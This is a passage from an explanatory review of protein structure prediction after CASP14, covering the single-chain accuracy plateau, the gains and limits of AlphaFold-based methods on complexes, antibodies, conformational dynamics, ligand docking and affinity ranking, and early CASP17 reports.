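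If this is right, AlphaFold2 has learned something general about which structures are stable, and a lookup table of protein families would not explain its performance. But researchers cannot extract this knowledge from the network as a theory. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly says that AlphaFold2 does not derive a structure from a compact theory of folding.

Lupas and colleagues considered the demand for understanding another matter of semantics. They were right about the claim that CASP tested, but the lack of a theory still matters in practice. A physical theory would help scientists predict where the method should fail. Without one, they depend on the network's confidence scores and further tests.

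### Single-chain results since 2020

Later CASP rounds provided such tests. In CASP15, 39 of the 109 units the assessors scored were in the free modeling class, a larger share than in CASP14, but the best models were still slightly more accurate. No group stood out as AlphaFold2 had, and most of the leading groups used AlphaFold2 in some way. The best method entirely independent of it ranked 28th.

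Simpkin and colleagues found that many of the remaining local errors lay where a protein touched another chain or a neighboring molecule in the crystal, or where the crystal data suggested movement. They cautioned against counting all of these as mistakes by the programs. But they found room for improvement in predicting the side chains buried inside proteins. Experiments usually locate these better than side chains on the surface, so experimental error is a less convincing explanation for the mismatches there.

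CASP16 brought almost no further gain in single-chain accuracy, even though AlphaFold3 had become available. Reviewing that round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues attributed this to experimental error, arguing that for most proteins, models already agree with experiment about as well as they can. The main change was fewer poor models. The *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors did not miss the fold of any evaluation unit, and it calls the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved".

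In CASP16, 33 of the 54 units (about 61%) had at least one model that scored 90 or more. That share was no higher than in 2020, although the two sets of targets are not directly comparable. Of the other 21 units, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues, and one of those three was an NMR structure.

Either experimental error or a weakness that the programs share could explain a plateau, since most of the successful programs build on AlphaFold. The effect of size is consistent with both explanations. Large proteins may be harder to predict, but experimenters also often study them by cryo-electron microscopy, which gave less precise structures in CASP14. To distinguish the two explanations, the organizers would need to know how much independent experimental structures of the same protein differ.

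Some of the problems the assessors listed were clearly faults of the methods. Predictors had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular local structure and shapes that change when chains bind to each other. Most groups were also poor at choosing the best of their own models. The organizers' scores are for the best model from any group, so they are somewhat higher than a user of any one program can expect.

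The organizers shifted their attention to such weaknesses in CASP17, which began releasing targets in late April 2026. CASP (2026) placed single chains in a category for difficult proteins and complexes. It asked laboratories for membrane proteins, proteins with few known relatives and very large proteins. In their review of CASP16, the organizers had found no difference in accuracy between membrane proteins and others, but the comparison included only 15 membrane units from three rounds.

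The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day, Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had ranked first for single chains. The team's system gathers additional evolutionary information and selects among models from several prediction programs. The ranking cannot show whether accuracy has risen above the plateau of 2024, because it only compares the team with its competitors and doesn't measure how close its models came to the experimental structures.

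## What did the verdict leave open about complexes, dynamics and ligands?

The organizers limited their verdict to single, ordered proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues noted in the overview that most proteins are not monomers, and that most biology involves interactions with other proteins, DNA, RNA or small molecules. Proteins also move, and some have no fixed shape. CASP14 provided much less evidence about interactions, motion and disorder than about the structures of single chains, but the organizers made several forecasts that later rounds have tested.

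### Complexes in CASP14

In CASP14, 39 groups predicted the structures of 22 complexes, eight of which contained more than one kind of protein. Twelve of the 22 were also targets in CAPRI (Critical Assessment of Predicted Interactions), a sister experiment that began in 2001 and covers protein complexes. Most of the targets were obligate assemblies, whose chains normally occur only together, so the results provided little evidence about proteins that bind briefly and separate again. The organizers saw little overall progress since CASP13.

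Groups made the most accurate models when the PDB held a related complex whose arrangement they could copy. For other targets, many groups used docking programs, which take a finished model of each chain and search for positions where the surfaces match in shape and electric charge. Some groups also used neural networks to predict which residues touch across the interface, the surface where two chains meet. This produced some of the best models, though the gains were modest.

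Docking works poorly if a chain changes shape when it binds, because the model of the separate chain then lacks the surface that the partner fits. It also has trouble with intertwined chains, because no movement of two finished models will thread one through the other. The assessor Ezgi Karaca found that at least two targets, T1061 and T1070, change shape substantially when their chains come together, and rated both as difficult in slides for the CASP14 conference (Karaca, 2020). Three more targets had intertwined chains, and two were coiled coils, in which helices wind around each other. The flagellum subunit that lowered the single-chain scores was an extreme case of the same problem.

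The organizers still expected much better results in the next round, for four reasons. The assessors for protein function had shown that docking becomes much more effective with more accurate models of the separate chains. Deep learning methods for predicting contacts across an interface were still at an early stage. David Baker's group had a program that folds and docks chains together, so their shapes can change as they bind. The group had also recently reported that a network developed for single proteins could predict complexes directly.

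### The jump in CASP15

Predictions of complexes improved greatly in 2022. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) counted a target as a success if at least one model scored above 0.5 on each of four measures. The share of successes rose from 31% in CASP14 to 90% (37 of 41) in CASP15. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* (Lensink, Brysbaert and colleagues, 2023) reported models in the CAPRI assessors' stricter "high-quality" category for about 40% of targets, up from 8% two years earlier.

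Both teams attributed the jump to AlphaFold. In the 18 months after CASP14, researchers found that AlphaFold2 could model some complexes if they joined the partners' sequences into a single input. DeepMind then trained a similar network on complexes from the PDB and released it as AlphaFold-Multimer. The organizers were therefore right that networks built for single proteins would carry over to complexes, although the program responsible for the jump came from DeepMind, not Baker's group.

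AlphaFold-Multimer predicts all the chains together, so it doesn't have to start from the shape each chain has alone. It can also use correlated mutations between proteins, which show up when researchers pair partner sequences from the same organism and align the pairs.

### Complexes in CASP16

CASP's main measure for complexes is the interface contact score (ICS), which compares the contacts between chains in the model with those in the experimental structure. Zhang and colleagues counted two residues from different chains as a contact if they lie within 5 angstroms of each other. The score combines precision, the share of the model's contacts that are correct, with recall, the share of the real contacts that the model contains:

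ICS = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an interface has 50 contacts, and a model predicts 40, of which 36 are correct. Precision is 36/40 = 0.9, recall is 36/50 = 0.72, and the ICS is 0.8 out of a maximum of 1.

In CASP16, the best models of the 40 targets had a median ICS of about 0.8. In their review of that round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues had no data on the highest ICS that experimental error allows, but they thought it was probably above this median. Models of complexes, unlike single-chain predictions, therefore still had room to improve.

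Individual groups did worse than this. Zhang and colleagues also used DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of correct contacts with two measures of how far the chains are out of position. For about half of the targets, most groups scored below 0.5. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy.

Progress on complexes since 2022 was moderate at best. CASP16's targets were easier than CASP15's, so the assessors matched each one with a CASP15 target on which a standard AlphaFold server had done about equally well. After matching, the average DockQ of the best models rose from 0.67 to 0.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). A second analysis, which repeatedly resampled the CASP15 targets, supported a real but moderate gain.

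DeepMind did not enter CASP16, but it made AlphaFold3 available through a web server as the round began, and Arne Elofsson's group submitted the server's models. AlphaFold3 can model DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. It produces coordinates by diffusion, starting from random atomic positions and removing the randomness step by step, so repeated runs give different models. On protein complexes it was only a little better than AlphaFold2. The best groups did better than both, mainly by improving the sequence alignments, generating thousands of models and selecting among them.

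Selecting the best model was often the weak step. AlphaFold3 ranked the best of its five models first for only 25% of targets, when a random choice would give 20%. Most of the leading groups did so for less than 40%.

Nearly every group failed to model some complexes accurately. H1265, an assembly of 27 chains from the human immune system, has two kinds of subunit that touch each other in four ways. The correlated mutations from the four interfaces overlap and are hard to separate, and no group found the right overall arrangement. T1270o has a large hole in the middle that most models lacked. AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold3 tend to build compact structures. For T1218o, a pair of bacterial toxin molecules, the PDB contained a related pair that would have served as a template. Both AlphaFold programs use templates only for single chains, and their DockQ scores were close to zero. The three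 best models came from groups that used docking, and the top one scored 0.56.

Until CASP16, the organizers told predictors how many copies of each chain a complex contains (its stoichiometry). A biologist often doesn't know this without a structure. In CASP16 the organizers withheld the numbers at first. The leading groups inferred them correctly for more than 70% of targets, most of which had simple stoichiometries such as one copy of each chain. Many groups failed on two complexes with one copy of each chain because a related structure in the PDB contained two copies of each. Over half of the leading groups improved their average DockQ by more than 0.05 once they had the correct numbers. The usual CASP scores for complexes therefore measure performance on an easier task than prediction from sequence alone.

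### Antibodies and antigens

Prediction is least reliable for antibodies bound to their antigens, the molecules they recognize. An immune system makes new antibodies during an organism's lifetime, so an antibody and its antigen usually have not evolved together and have no correlated mutations for a network to use. Related structures in the PDB rarely help either, because the loops that bind the antigen vary so much between antibodies.

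CASP16 had eight such targets. Zhang and colleagues generated 5,000 AlphaFold3 models for each, and for five targets at least one model had a DockQ of 0.49 or higher. When the assessors selected models by AlphaFold3's own confidence score, they got a model that good for only two of those five. For H1244, none of the 5,000 models was even acceptable, and neither was any model that the CASP16 groups submitted.

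The group kozakovvajda got the best results, with an average DockQ well above the 0.27 of the selected AlphaFold3 models. It is named after Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda, who had led the CASP14 analysis behind the forecast that better single-chain models would improve docking. The group used AlphaFold to generate varied models of the separate proteins, then searched billions of ways to dock them. It refined the most promising results partly with AlphaFold-Multimer and used that program's confidence scores for the final ranking.

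This success supports the forecast for only one class of complex. The organizers could not tell how much of it came from the docking and how much from AlphaFold. Eight targets are too few to establish a lasting advantage, and the group's docking server had done no better than the standard AlphaFold server on the antibody targets of CASP15.

A benchmark in *AbGaze* (2026), which presents a network for antibody design, shows the same gap between how accurately networks predict an antibody's shape and how accurately they predict its binding. All the networks scored at least 0.97 out of 1 for overall structure, but the best average DockQ, which measures the accuracy of the predicted binding interface on the same scale, was 0.435. The comparison did not include AlphaFold3.

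CASP gave immune complexes their own category in CASP17 and called them "a major failure area for current deep learning methods". Mao and Yang reported that the team that ranked first for single chains also ranked first for immune complexes, for complexes overall and for predicting the number of chains. Mao and Yang gave no accuracy scores for these categories either.

### Dynamics and disorder

The organizers made fewer predictions about protein motion because CASP14 had little data on it. They noted that AlphaFold2 sometimes produced different structures for the same flexible or disordered region. One region of T1053, a bacterial enzyme, is missing from the crystal structure because it has no fixed position there, and AlphaFold2's five models gave it two different shapes. Such variety might reflect real motion or only the network's uncertainty. The organizers pointed out that the field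 lacks experimental data for checking predictions of disorder.

The organizers' one example of flexibility between domains was the membrane transporter T1024, and they wrote that the models had reproduced its flexibility. However, *Multi-domain and complex protein structure prediction using inter-domain interactions from deep learning* gives AlphaFold2's full-length prediction a TM-score of 0.797 against the single experimental structure. TM-score measures similarity in overall shape from 0 to 1, and a newer program that places the domains separately scored 0.957. For a protein that moves, a low score can come from a wrong model or from a correct model of another state, so T1024 is weak evidence either way.

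The organizers expected that, if ligand docking became good enough, methods would eventually handle allosteric changes, in which a molecule binding at one site alters the protein's shape elsewhere. They considered fast motions out of reach for the new networks and left them to molecular dynamics, which simulates the forces on each atom over time.

CASP began testing predictions of multiple shapes in 2022, on a few targets and with mixed results. CASP16 had ten targets with several distinct shapes, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one of these, T1214, had accurate models of a previously unknown state. T1214 is a porin, a barrel-shaped protein, and some strands of its barrel bend inward to touch a ligand. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports that the most successful groups generated many AlphaFold2 models from improved alignments and then chose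 among them by estimated quality. Predictions were still much less accurate than for targets with a single shape.

Researchers disagree about whether these methods succeed only when all the relevant shapes are in the training data. If so, a network may just be reproducing known shapes, and would be of little help with a protein whose second state nobody has seen. The CASP16 results fit this view, because all five partial successes, including the porin, had at least partial templates in the PDB. But in CASP15, several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make two chains exchange part of their folds, although this exchange had not been seen before.

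One such case refutes the strictest version of the claim, but it doesn't show that networks can usually find new states. CASP is also not well suited to settle the question. When the PDB contains similar shapes, assessors can't easily tell whether a method used them, and a model that matches no known structure may represent a real state that experimenters have not yet observed.

CASP16 also tested motion that has no distinct states. The target was a protein from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* with two domains joined by a flexible six-residue linker, and groups had to predict how often the domains take each position. They could submit up to 1,000 shapes, each with a frequency, for the natural linker and one other version. The assessors compared the predictions with NMR data and with measurements of how the molecules scatter X-rays in solution. None of the 35 submissions, including those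 that used approximate molecular dynamics, came close to matching both. The submissions that fit the X-ray data best did not rank high on the NMR data, and it was unclear how much experimental error affected the comparison.

Even a correct list of a protein's shapes and how often it takes each one would not show how quickly it changes from one shape to another. Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues (2026) made this point about structure prediction in general in *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction*, and noted that folding researchers have no shared collection of measured motions comparable to the PDB.

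CASP17 again included proteins that take a few distinct shapes, as well as targets for which experimenters have only low-resolution data of several kinds. Mao and Yang's report contains no results or rankings for this category.

### Ligands

CASP14 did not directly test where a small molecule binds to a protein. The overview gave indirect evidence. The function assessors had shown that more accurate protein models improve the results of existing docking programs, and AlphaFold2 had correctly predicted the shape of binding sites for zinc and heme without modeling the ligands. The organizers expected benefits for drug design if the new deep learning methods for docking were "as effective as claimed".

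CASP introduced a ligand category in 2022. For CASP16, the drug companies Roche and Idorsia provided four sets totaling 228 complexes. The organizers scored each prediction by the RMSD between the predicted and experimental positions of the ligand's atoms. They ran AlphaFold3 for comparison, and it comfortably beat every participating group, with a median error just over 1 angstrom. AutoDock Vina, a popular traditional docking program, did worse, mainly because of one of the four sets.

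Researchers usually count an error of up to 2.5 angstroms as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought 1 angstrom was a more realistic limit for a chemist choosing which compound to make next. Only about half of AlphaFold3's predictions met that limit, and some were far enough off to raise the average error to nearly 2 angstroms. For almost every target, though, at least one group had an accurate model, so combining several programs could help if researchers had a reliable way to choose among their answers.

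These were fairly easy tests. The proteins were well-known drug targets, and the PDB already held structures of them with other ligands, often including fragments of the test compounds. Of the 228 complexes, 189 involved the same protein, autotaxin, so the overall median probably reflects that protein more than any other.

The organizers cited a separate benchmark in which such methods were much less accurate on less familiar complexes. CASP16 had only one target that involved a search for new classes of compound. It came from CACHE, a community experiment that the overview had described as about to start. One group predicted the ligand's position accurately, but one target is too few to tell how often that would happen.

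Drug designers also need to know how tightly a compound binds, its affinity. CASP16 measured predictions of affinity with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same compounds. For every pair of compounds, it checks whether the prediction puts them in the same order as the experiment:

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

In CASP16, the best ranking of ligands by binding affinity had a Kendall's tau of just 0.42, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. If there were no ties, about 71% of pairs were in the right order. The predictions did not improve when the organizers gave participants the experimental structures of the complexes, so errors in the predicted structures can't have been the main obstacle. Better structure prediction alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

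More recent work shows that affinity prediction can still be useful for finding drug candidates. *Computational outputs for: Discovery of Nanomolar CDK2 Inhibitors Using Boltz-2* (Aspuru-Guzik) describes a search for compounds that block CDK2, an enzyme involved in cell division. The researchers used Boltz-2, which predicts both the structure of a complex and its affinity, to screen a virtual library of 10,000 compounds. They made 57 compounds and found some effective at nanomolar concentrations, which is typical of strong drug candidates. But a search needs only a few successes, while tau measures the ranking of every compound. The enzyme family is also very well studied, with 10,402 known inhibitors that the researchers compared with their own compounds.

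More data may help with unfamiliar targets. The OpenBind project aims to produce 500,000 experimental structures of protein–ligand complexes in five years. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reported that the project had released its first open-source prediction model and 717 new structures for testing prediction programs. CASP17 also included ligands and sought a wider range of targets than CASP16, but Mao and Yang reported no rankings or scores for them.

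Scarce data is also probably the main reason deep learning has done poorly on RNA. In CASP16, almost all RNA models were inaccurate unless a related structure was available, and the best deep learning methods did no better than traditional ones. In its 2026 call for targets, CASP reported that a later competition on the data science platform Kaggle had led to the same conclusion, though new methods were appearing quickly.
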